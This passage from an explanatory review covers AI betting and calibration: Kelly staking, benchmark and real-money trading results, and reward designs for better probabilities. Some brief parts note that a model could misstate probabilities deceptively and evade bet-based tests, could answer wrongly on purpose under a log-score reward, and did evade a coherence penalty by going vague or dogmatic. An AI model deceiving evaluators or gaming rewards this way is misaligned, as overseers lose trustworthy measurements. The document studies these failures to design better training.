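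Bets also can't expose every false report. A person who lies about a probability stands to lose money if she bets as if the lie were true. A model has no money at stake, so it could state a false probability and then make every choice to match. Yamin and colleagues note that their tests would not detect deception by a sufficiently sophisticated model.

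## Deciding how much to stake

A bettor can estimate the odds well, pick the right side of every bet and still lose most of her money by staking too much. Gains and losses multiply, so a win of 30% followed by a loss of 30% turns £100 into £91. Researchers have let language models choose stakes over a football season, a World Cup and several weeks of real trading. The models' probabilities were rarely better than the market's, and some models lost all their money.

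### The Kelly stake

Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction *f* of her money on a bet that she wins with probability *p*. If a win pays *r* for every 1 staked, it multiplies her money by 1 + *rf*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets she wins a share *p* of them, so the logarithm of her money grows per bet by

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *rf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake would make no difference, which is where *pr*/(1 + *rf*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives the Kelly stake, which John Kelly published in 1956:

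*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*))/*r*.

The top of the fraction is the expected gain per 1 staked, so a bet with no expected gain gets no stake. For a contract that costs *q* and pays 1, the formula simplifies to (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

At even odds, *r* is 1 and the Kelly stake is 2*p* − 1. If the true chance of winning is 0.55, the bettor should stake 10% of her bankroll. Her growth rate is then 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 = 0.005, or about 0.5% a bet.

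Now suppose she believes the chance is 0.65 when it is really 0.55. She stakes 30%, and her money typically shrinks by about 1.6% a bet, even though each bet has an expected gain of 3% of her money. Over many series of 100 bets, her average result would be a large profit, but nearly all of it would come from a few very lucky series. In a typical series she loses most of her money. The table shows what £100 becomes after 100 bets at even odds if she wins 55 of them.

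| Stake | Growth per bet | £100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | £146 |
| 7.5% | 0.47% | £160 |
| 10% (Kelly) | 0.50% | £165 |
| 20% | −0.01% | £99 |
| 30% | −1.62% | £20 |

She loses a quarter of her growth if she stakes half the right amount, and all of it if she stakes double. A bettor who is unsure of her probabilities should therefore err towards small stakes. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, notes that most systems using the Kelly rule stake only a fraction of what it recommends. The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the recommended amount because its probability is an estimate. If the overconfident bettor did the same, she would stake 7.5% of her money, and it would grow almost as fast as possible.

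Staking less than the full Kelly amount has the same effect as trusting one's own probability less. The Kelly stake on a contract is proportional to *p* − *q*, the gap between the bettor's probability and the market price, so staking a quarter of it is the same as moving the probability three quarters of the way to the market price and then staking in full.

### Closer to the truth than the market

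The same result holds for bets with several outcomes. Let *q*(*x*) be the market's price for outcome *x*, *p*(*x*) the bettor's probability and *p\**(*x*) the true probability. If the prices add up to 1 and she divides all her money among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, her growth per bet is

Σ *p\**(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = KL(*p\** to *q*) − KL(*p\** to *p*).

Her money grows if her KL divergence from the truth is smaller than the market's, and shrinks if it is larger. In the example, the market's 0.50 is 0.005 from the truth on this measure and her 0.65 is 0.021 away, which gives the loss of 1.6% a bet. (With two outcomes, dividing all the money this way is equivalent to the simple Kelly stake, because a pair of opposite contracts just returns its cost.)

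A forecaster can be more accurate than the market by one measure and less accurate by another. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster says 64%, 32% and 4%. Her expected Brier score is slightly better than the market's, yet she loses 28% of her money on average if she uses Kelly betting. The growth formula uses a logarithm, which heavily penalizes giving only 4% to the most likely outcome, so the market is the better forecaster by that measure.

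Gu and colleagues propose choosing the bets to suit the score. For the Brier score, the forecaster buys contracts on each outcome in proportion to *p* − *q*, and sells them where that is negative. With 2(*p* − *q*) contracts on each outcome, her expected profit is

(market's expected Brier score − hers) + Σ (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*))²,

less whatever she loses by moving the price as she trades. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all the outcomes. In the example this comes to 0.062 + 0.078 = 0.14, a profit where Kelly made a loss. The second term is never negative, so a forecaster can also profit without being more accurate than the market. If the true chance is 0.6, the price 0.5 and her forecast 0.9, she is further from the truth than the market, but every contract she buys still gains 0.1 on average.

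In tests on thousands of AI forecasts, Gu and colleagues found that only strategies of this kind reliably turned accuracy into profit. The guarantee covers only the average profit per bet, so a bettor who bets too much at a time can still go broke.

All of these formulas leave out the bookmaker's margin, which can remove most of the value of a small advantage over the market. At odds of 1.90 instead of 2.00, the bettor with a true chance of 0.55 should halve her stake to 5% of her bankroll, and her growth falls from 0.50% to 0.11% a bet.

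### A season of English football

Grady and colleagues at the company General Reasoning released KellyBench in April 2026 to test whether AI agents could put all this into practice. Each agent bets through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time, and tries to grow its money as much as possible in the long run. It starts with £220, scaled up to £100,000 in the published results.

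On each of the season's 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds just before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or the total being over or under 2.5 goals, and must place at least one bet before moving on. It has match results from 1993, past odds, and detailed player statistics from 2008. It can write and run programs on this data but has no internet access. After each matchday it receives the new results and can update its methods. A season takes 500 to 1,000 actions, and one run with GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

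The season's results were probably in the models' training data. Grady and colleagues told the models to follow a fixed set of rules for choosing bets and threatened to ban them from betting if they relied on memory or intuition. In one run GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley, but it still used its statistical model. Any use of memory would have raised the returns, so it can't explain the losses.

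Five models each played the season five times at their highest reasoning settings. The fourth column shows each model's log loss minus the market's on the bets the model placed. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened, so a positive gap means the market was more accurate.

| Model | Average return | Best and worst run | Log loss minus market's | Expert rubric score |
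|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1%, −32.9% | 0.016 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5%, −44.7% | 0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3%, −100% | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7%, −100% | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7%, −100% | 0.080 | 12.7% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. Grady and colleagues worked with people who had worked at professional betting funds to draw up a rubric of 45 criteria, worth 52 points in total. The criteria include staking a fraction of the Kelly stake and treating newly promoted teams differently.

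Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor predictions, which bad staking then made worse. The log loss gaps support this but probably overstate how poor the predictions were. A bettor picks the matches where her probability differs most from the market's, and those are often the ones she has misjudged. Her predictions for all the matches might compare better with the market's.

### What went wrong

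Before the season's opening match, for example, a statistical model that a Claude Opus 4.6 agent had trained gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds of 8.0 implied a 12.5% chance. A full Kelly stake would have been 32% of the agent's money. The agent staked a quarter of that, £17, on Burnley and £11 on two other bets on the match, and lost all three.

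The agent then worked out that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win. Its quarter-Kelly stakes had limited its losses, so it still had money to bet after it built a new model that combined its own estimates with the bookmakers' odds. It recovered from a low of £135 to finish the season at £219, almost exactly what it had started with.

Most runs went worse. In 22 of the 25, the agents had trouble with promoted teams because there was little or no recent top-division data on those teams. One GLM-5 agent realised on the first day that it had no data on Luton and refused to bet on their matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams. The agents also misjudged draws or long shots in 22 runs.

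In their reasoning, nearly all the agents discussed the right staking rule, Kelly staking, but many didn't apply it. In 9 runs the agent bet without a principled rule, and in 7 it wrote code for the Kelly stake but never ran it. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, got stuck sending garbled commands, and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. A Gemini agent calculated its stakes from a fixed £200 instead of its current balance. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reports that correctly attributed its losses partly to its fixed 25% draw probability, but it didn't change the number.

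Other runs failed because the agent lost track of the task. In 8 of them, the agent announced that the season was over while matches remained, and one Kimi agent did so 39 times. In simple tests, strong models usually act on the probabilities they have just stated, but KellyBench requires the same consistency over hundreds of steps, where an agent has to remember its plan and check that its code carries it out.

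The agents that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, while those that never did lost 70.0%. Some of that difference must come from the models, since GPT-5.4 and Claude did most of the updating and were also better at other parts of the task. One GPT-5.4 agent compared its predictions with the market's, found them slightly worse, and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays. The Kelly stake for a bettor with no advantage is zero, and a penny is as close to that as the rules allow.

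### How much the season proves

The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% makes KellyBench hard to beat. A bettor who picked at random would lose about 5% of what she staked. If she staked 5% of her money on each of 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed, she would expect to lose about a quarter of her money over the season. So an average return of −8% doesn't suggest that GPT-5.4 chose its bets badly, although its stakes varied too much between runs for an exact comparison. The requirement to bet matters much less than the margin, because the agent can stake as little as a penny.

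The Premier League is also one of the most closely studied betting markets, and its odds just before kick-off reflect injuries and line-ups that the agents couldn't see. Grady and colleagues accept this, but argue that the agents failed to use the data they did have, since almost none looked at the player statistics.

Two people also tried the task, with a week each to build a model. One had two years' experience of modelling football, placed only 39 bets and made 5.1%. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than any AI model's average, but each person produced only one result, and three of the AI runs beat the 5.1%. By the profitable bettor's own probabilities, his strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. A standard statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models.

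Further tests on Claude Opus 4.6, with three runs each, checked whether the set-up had held it back. Average returns fell slightly when the model was given more than 30 research papers on sports prediction, and also when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for agents. Showing Claude the experts' rubric helped, raising its rubric score to 55.0% and cutting its average loss to 0.7%. Claude could evidently carry out a much better strategy than it came up with by itself. But three runs give only weak evidence about returns, and nobody tested teams of agents.

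Luck also has a large effect on results over one season. When Grady and colleagues reshuffled the daily results of Claude's five runs 50,000 times, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. GPT-5.4's best run, which gained 34%, would have lost money without one £8.64 bet that won at odds of 10. The differences between the best and worst models are more reliable. Claude and GPT-5.4 both did significantly better than Gemini and Kimi, but neither did significantly better than the other.

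### The 2026 World Cup

Newer versions of GPT and Claude bet on a tournament whose results could not have been in their training data. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. The agents searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money on each match.

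The four agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities followed the market's almost exactly. On a Brier score summed over all three outcomes, the market scored 0.469 and the agents 0.471 to 0.483. Ding and colleagues conclude that no agent beat the market. But Claude and Grok did very slightly better than the market on log loss, so it would be fairer to say that the best agents matched it.

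Their betting was much less alike.

| Agent | Bets | Total staked | Return on stakes | Share of bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |

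The paper says that all four agents lost money when they bet against the market, but its figures show that Grok gained 33% on its five such bets. Five bets are too few to show whether Grok tends to gain or lose money this way.

The returns mostly reflect how often each agent backed favourites, in a tournament where favourites did unusually well. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%. Grok backed the favourite 95% of the time and earned almost exactly that. Claude's loss could also be ordinary bad luck. A bettor with no advantage who made 73 equal bets at odds of 3 would do at least that badly about one time in seven, even if the bookmaker took no margin.

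Ding and colleagues describe Grok's staking as similar to Kelly's because it staked more when it was more confident, with a correlation of 0.85. But a Kelly stake depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the one implied by the odds. If both are 80%, the Kelly stake is zero. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. Claude staked more on less likely results when it thought the odds were too generous, which is closer to Kelly's rule. But its probabilities were no more accurate than the market's, so it had no good reason to trust its own judgement over the market's. With forecasts so close to the market and a margin of about 5%, all four agents would have skipped most matches under Kelly's rule. Gemini bet on all but one, staking $84 on average.

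### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%, even though a cap of 15% of the account on any one market prevented the worst staking errors. Models that did more research did no better.

On Polymarket, the same models lost only 1.1% on average. They could search the whole exchange for markets there, while on Kalshi they had a fixed list. They also traded on Polymarket for only a month, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

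The agents made a new decision every 15 to 45 minutes, and frequent trading is expensive. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. The buyer profits on average only if the event's probability is above 51.75%, and she pays a second fee if she sells before the event. Gu and colleagues describe a similar pattern on another leaderboard, where every AI agent lost money although several forecast better than the market.

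Others report large profits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A founder of FutureSearch, another forecasting company, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rose or fell. The blog's author believes both. But the figures come from people who sell AI forecasts, and the post includes no trading records.

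Gu and colleagues also traded on Kalshi with real money for a month and describe the return as very encouraging. They say the trial was a check that their method would work despite fees and thin markets, and they warn that it is not trading advice. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that skilled traders can profit there.

### Skill, luck and selection

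If the Kalshi story is true, luck alone is a poor explanation for it. A bettor with no advantage can't expect to gain money however she sizes her bets, so her chance of multiplying it by 57,000 is at most 1 in 57,000. Growth that large is possible with an advantage. At 0.5% a bet, the rate for a 55% chance at even odds, it would take about 2,200 successive bets, or roughly ten a day. It is still important to check whether the founder added money along the way, and whether the profit came from forecasting or from something else, such as spotting inconsistent prices. By the same reasoning, an investor with no advantage could have up to an 80% chance of beating the stock market by 25%, so the claim of a 25% lead is much weaker without details of how long it took and how widely the returns varied.

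Any single success is hard to interpret because it may have been selected from many attempts. If 25 companies had each run one of the KellyBench seasons, three would have made a profit, two of them more than 30%, and the other 22 would probably not have publicized their results. Rankings change quickly for the same reason. Preseen's system came third in the Metaculus Cup in spring 2026 and had fallen to about fortieth partway through the summer contest.

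Profit is also a noisy measure of forecasting skill, because it depends on stakes and timing as well as accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose publishing each agent's probabilities before the outcome and comparing their Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment. They calculate that detecting a true advantage of 0.02 with 80% reliability would take about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 about four times as many. The World Cup's 104 matches are too few for either. Profits also need a long record. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 780 bets at even odds to distinguish a bettor who wins 55% of the time from one who wins half. Yet *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), which follows thousands of AI agents trading cryptocurrencies, notes that most evaluations rank such agents by their profits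 over hours or days.

A convincing claim of skill would therefore include a complete account history, with deposits, fees and any failed accounts. The trader would name the account before the results were known, and publish a probability and the market price for every bet. Such a record might still be of little use for predicting future profits. When Astral Codex Ten asked Preseen's founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rival systems were now competing for the rest.

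## Training models to give better odds

Overconfidence loses bettors money, and the usual way of training language models to reason encourages it. Researchers have tried rewards that work like bets, examples from an ideal reasoner, and penalties for probabilities that an opponent could exploit. All three improved the probabilities that small models gave, mostly with little loss of accuracy. But the penalties can backfire, because a model can avoid them by answering 50% to everything or by becoming certain of things that are false.

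### Why right-or-wrong rewards lead to confident guesses

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose the question is a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess scores about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this kind of marking, admitting ignorance is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

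The tests that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

The usual reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The trained model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers. A model that claimed to be certain every time would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, the trained model answered 53.9% correctly,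 and both scores again equaled the share of wrong answers, at 0.46. Training had barely changed accuracy on those sets but had raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues suggest adding a confidence target to each question, an instruction to answer only if the chance of being right is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

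*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should decline, while one that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. The rule is equivalent to a bet. Someone who buys four contracts on her own answer at 0.75 each pays 3 and receives 4 if she is right, so she gains 1 or loses 3.

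The instructions have to state the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others. When the threshold is stated, a researcher can vary it and check whether the model declines more questions as the penalty for errors rises.

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for marking tests and have not trained a model with it. As a reward with a single threshold of 75%, for example, it would treat a model that is 76% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. The Brier score avoids this problem because it averages the results of bets at every price.

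### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues built a reward from the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* that the answer is right, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

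If the model states confidence *q* in an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The first term is largest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero when *q* equals *p*. Maximizing the reward therefore doesn't require sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be wrong, each with a confidence of zero. Adding a point for each right answer removes this incentive, but it doesn't do so with the logarithmic score, which is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. A model would gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever it was less than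 about 65% sure. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with other proper scoring rules as long as the possible penalty is limited and the reward for a right answer is large enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To make some questions uncertain, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of them and both from another third. In each attempt, the model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its doubts and stated its confidence. A program compared the answer with the correct one and calculated the reward, and training favoured the attempts with higher rewards. The table compares the result with ordinary training, and with ordinary training plus a second model that only estimates whether the first is right.

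| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier-based reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to almost zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a model could also get a low calibration error by stating 62%, roughly its accuracy, every time, which would give a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model had a slightly better Brier score of 0.21, so it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, though not very well. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was 0.21, which is still large.

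Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier-based reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis. Skipping the analysis also cut the length of its responses by more than half.

A version trained on mathematics with the bet-like reward scored 72.7% on mathematics, against 72.9% with ordinary rewards, and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On other subjects it was slightly less accurate, at 50.9% against 52.5%. Damani and colleagues also tried a warm-up in which the model first copied 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, lower than before any training. They suspect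 that the warm-up erased some of the model's existing knowledge, which would mean that the copying, rather than the bet-like reward, reduced accuracy.

### Training only the confidence

Another way to protect accuracy is to leave the answers alone. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, describe confidence as the size of a bet and use the logarithmic score as the reward:

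reward = ln *q* if the answer is right, and ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong.

Under a logarithmic reward, a model that states a confidence of 0.9 receives −0.11 if its answer is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a stated confidence of 0.5 earns −0.69 either way. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is −0.61 when it states 0.7 and −0.76 when it exaggerates to 0.9. Apart from a constant, the reward equals the logarithmic growth of a bettor's money when she bets all of it at even odds, split between "right" and "wrong" according to her stated confidence.

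For each question, the model first writes an answer, which the software then treats as fixed. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number affects the reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the penalty just short of the ends of the scale because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Fixing the answers also stops the model from answering wrongly on purpose, so the logarithmic score is safe here, although it would be risky in a combined reward.

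The main experiment used Llama 3 8B and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that the model gave a randomly picked right answer higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one also rose, from 59% to 86%. A small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers was just as well calibrated, with an error of 0.019, but it ranked the right answer above the wrong one only 82% of the time.

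Results were weaker on other models and subjects. The calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.36 to 0.13, and that of Gemma 2 9B from 0.32 to 0.09. Without further training, the Llama model trained on trivia had an error of 0.11 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model. On questions about everyday situations, its error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for the untrained model, although it got better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. What the model learned about its own reliability on trivia therefore only partly carried over to other subjects. Neither this experiment nor the one by Damani and colleagues tested models with more than 9 billion parameters.

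### Better probabilities without better decisions

A model can learn to state better probabilities and still fail to use them. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tables of past cases, descriptions of the weather and notes about patients. They had built the problems from statistical models, so they knew the correct probability and could reward the model for coming close to it:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − correct probability)².

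This avoids much of the luck in rewards based on a single outcome, but it works only where somebody can calculate the correct probability. The training improved the stated probabilities in all three areas, but the decisions Sun and colleagues asked for in separate conversations improved much less.

Rewarding only the decisions improved them but hardly improved the stated probabilities, which suggests that the model had learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model had to state a probability before deciding.

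The most dependable method was to reward probabilities on half of the examples and decisions on the other half. Both improved, whether or not the model could see its stated probability when it decided. Sun and colleagues also tried having the model state a probability and then rewarding it for making the decision that followed from that number. This worked well within one conversation but less well when the two questions were asked separately. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. At least for small models, developers of an assistant that must act therefore need to train its decisions as well as its calibration.

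### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

A model can also learn by copying correct reasoning, if someone can calculate it. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this with a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the customer chose. It has to infer the customer's preferences from these choices.

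With only 624 possible customers, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all the customers as equally likely and revises its probabilities after each round. After five rounds, it correctly predicts the customer's choice on new sets of flights 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The language models were poor at this before training. Most did little better after five rounds than after one, and asking them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight.

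Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on ten conversations with each possible customer. In Bayesian teaching, the models learned to predict the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the early ones that turned out wrong. For comparison, other copies of the models learned from a teacher that knew the customer's preferences and was always right. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

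| Model | Untrained | Taught with correct answers | Taught with the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the all-knowing teacher's correct answers. This is probably because the teacher's first recommendations depend on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so the model cannot infer them from the text. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses always follow from the evidence so far, so a model that copies them has to learn how the evidence should affect its guess. Rewards based only on whether an answer is right have a similar weakness, because they reinforce a lucky guess as strongly as a justified one.

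The models trained on flights also did better at recommending hotels and at choosing real products in an online shop, a task too complicated for an exact Bayesian program. The method can therefore help with tasks where no such program is available, because the program is needed only for training. But the models copied recommendations and never stated a probability in training, so better recommendations are only indirect evidence of better probabilities. Current reasoning models can also apply Bayes' rule without this training when the prompt supplies the numbers, so Bayesian teaching would be most valuable for evidence that comes without numbers, such as a person's choices.

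### Penalising exploitable probabilities

The methods so far need a correct answer, a correct probability or an ideal teacher. Measuring coherence requires none of these, since a researcher can calculate, without knowing what will happen, how much an opponent could be sure to win by betting against a model's probabilities. Andrews proposes penalizing this arbitrage profit in training. A program would generate linked questions, collect the model's probabilities, calculate the largest guaranteed profit and adjust the model to reduce it. A second model could search for questions that the first answers incoherently. Andrews also proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices between goods or bets, but he has not trained a model with any of these penalties.

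Earlier researchers had improved coherence in other ways. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models from Google's T5 family on texts the models had generated themselves, and the models' degrees of belief gradually became coherent. Andrews also cites a 2025 experiment by Nikhil Chandak and others in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced arbitrage profits, although coherence was not part of the reward.

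Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried a simple version of the penalty. He first argues that predicting text leaves models exploitable. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the first group writes 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this data perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal prompt and 0.3 in a casual one. An opponent can buy a contract on the claim at 0.3, sell one at 0.7 and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, because the model's predictions are already perfect. Formality is good evidence about who wrote a text, but phrasing a question formally does not make the claim more likely.

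Dragonevskiy's penalty covers two kinds of bet. If a model gives a claim the probability *p* and its negation the probability *p*′, the opponent's guaranteed profit is |*p* + *p*′ − 1|/2. If the model gives the same claim *p* in one format and *r* in another, the profit is |*p* − *r*|/2. The two formats were yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, and the probabilities were token probabilities, not stated ones. Training minimises

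error on known facts + *λ* × arbitrage profit,

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

### Coherent by being vague or dogmatic

In the first experiment, on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the penalty almost eliminated the profit from negations. But in two of the four runs the model lost its ability to answer questions that require a chain of comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from a list of pairs. Dragonevskiy found that the model had avoided the penalty sometimes by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, and sometimes by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with whether the claims were true.

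Neither strategy incurs any penalty. A model that always answers 0.5 never contradicts itself on these two kinds of bet. A model that gives 1 to "the Earth is flat" and 0 to its negation, in both languages, is also consistent, so an opponent who can only combine these bets cannot guarantee a profit. Richer sets of questions would detect some of the vagueness, but a model could still give equal probabilities to all the possible outcomes. No test of logical consistency would detect the error in a model that consistently treats the Earth as flat.

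Dragonevskiy therefore added a Brier term for claims he knew to be true or false. It penalises both vague answers and confident mistakes. He left it out for claims about invented people and objects, because 0.5 is an honest answer to them. He also saved the model at intervals during training and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. The table shows averages over four runs for the first experiment and ten for the second.

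| Training | Profit from negations | Profit between formats | Facts right | Chains right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55% | 72% |
| First experiment: facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, penalty and Brier term | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

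With the Brier term, eight of the ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's test for avoiding a collapse, and one of the other two only just failed. The Brier term could not have produced the whole improvement in coherence, because when he used it without the penalty, the profit from negations fell to 0.118 and the profit between formats did not fall at all.

The successful method still depends on known answers. The penalty doesn't need them, so it can cover claims that nobody has checked, but only the facts and the Brier term tie the model's probabilities to the truth. Andrews likewise says, more generally, that his penalties should complement other training signals. Whether good calibration on checked questions carries over to unchecked ones is a separate problem.

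The balance between the terms also depends on the size of the model. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on the 7-billion-parameter version, one of four runs collapsed to 51% on facts. Four more runs, with either a weaker penalty or a stronger Brier term, were all stable. Before this training, this model had looked almost perfectly coherent on most of his checks, but it was also nearly certain of almost everything. A low arbitrage profit can therefore be a sign of dogmatism, so developers who track it should also track how extreme the probabilities are and how often they prove right.

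### Correcting the answers afterwards

An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the model as it is and replace its probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained small model. The share of claims the model put on the right side of 50% rose from 53% to 61% when he reconciled the probabilities of claims and their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% when he reconciled those of two wordings of the same claim.

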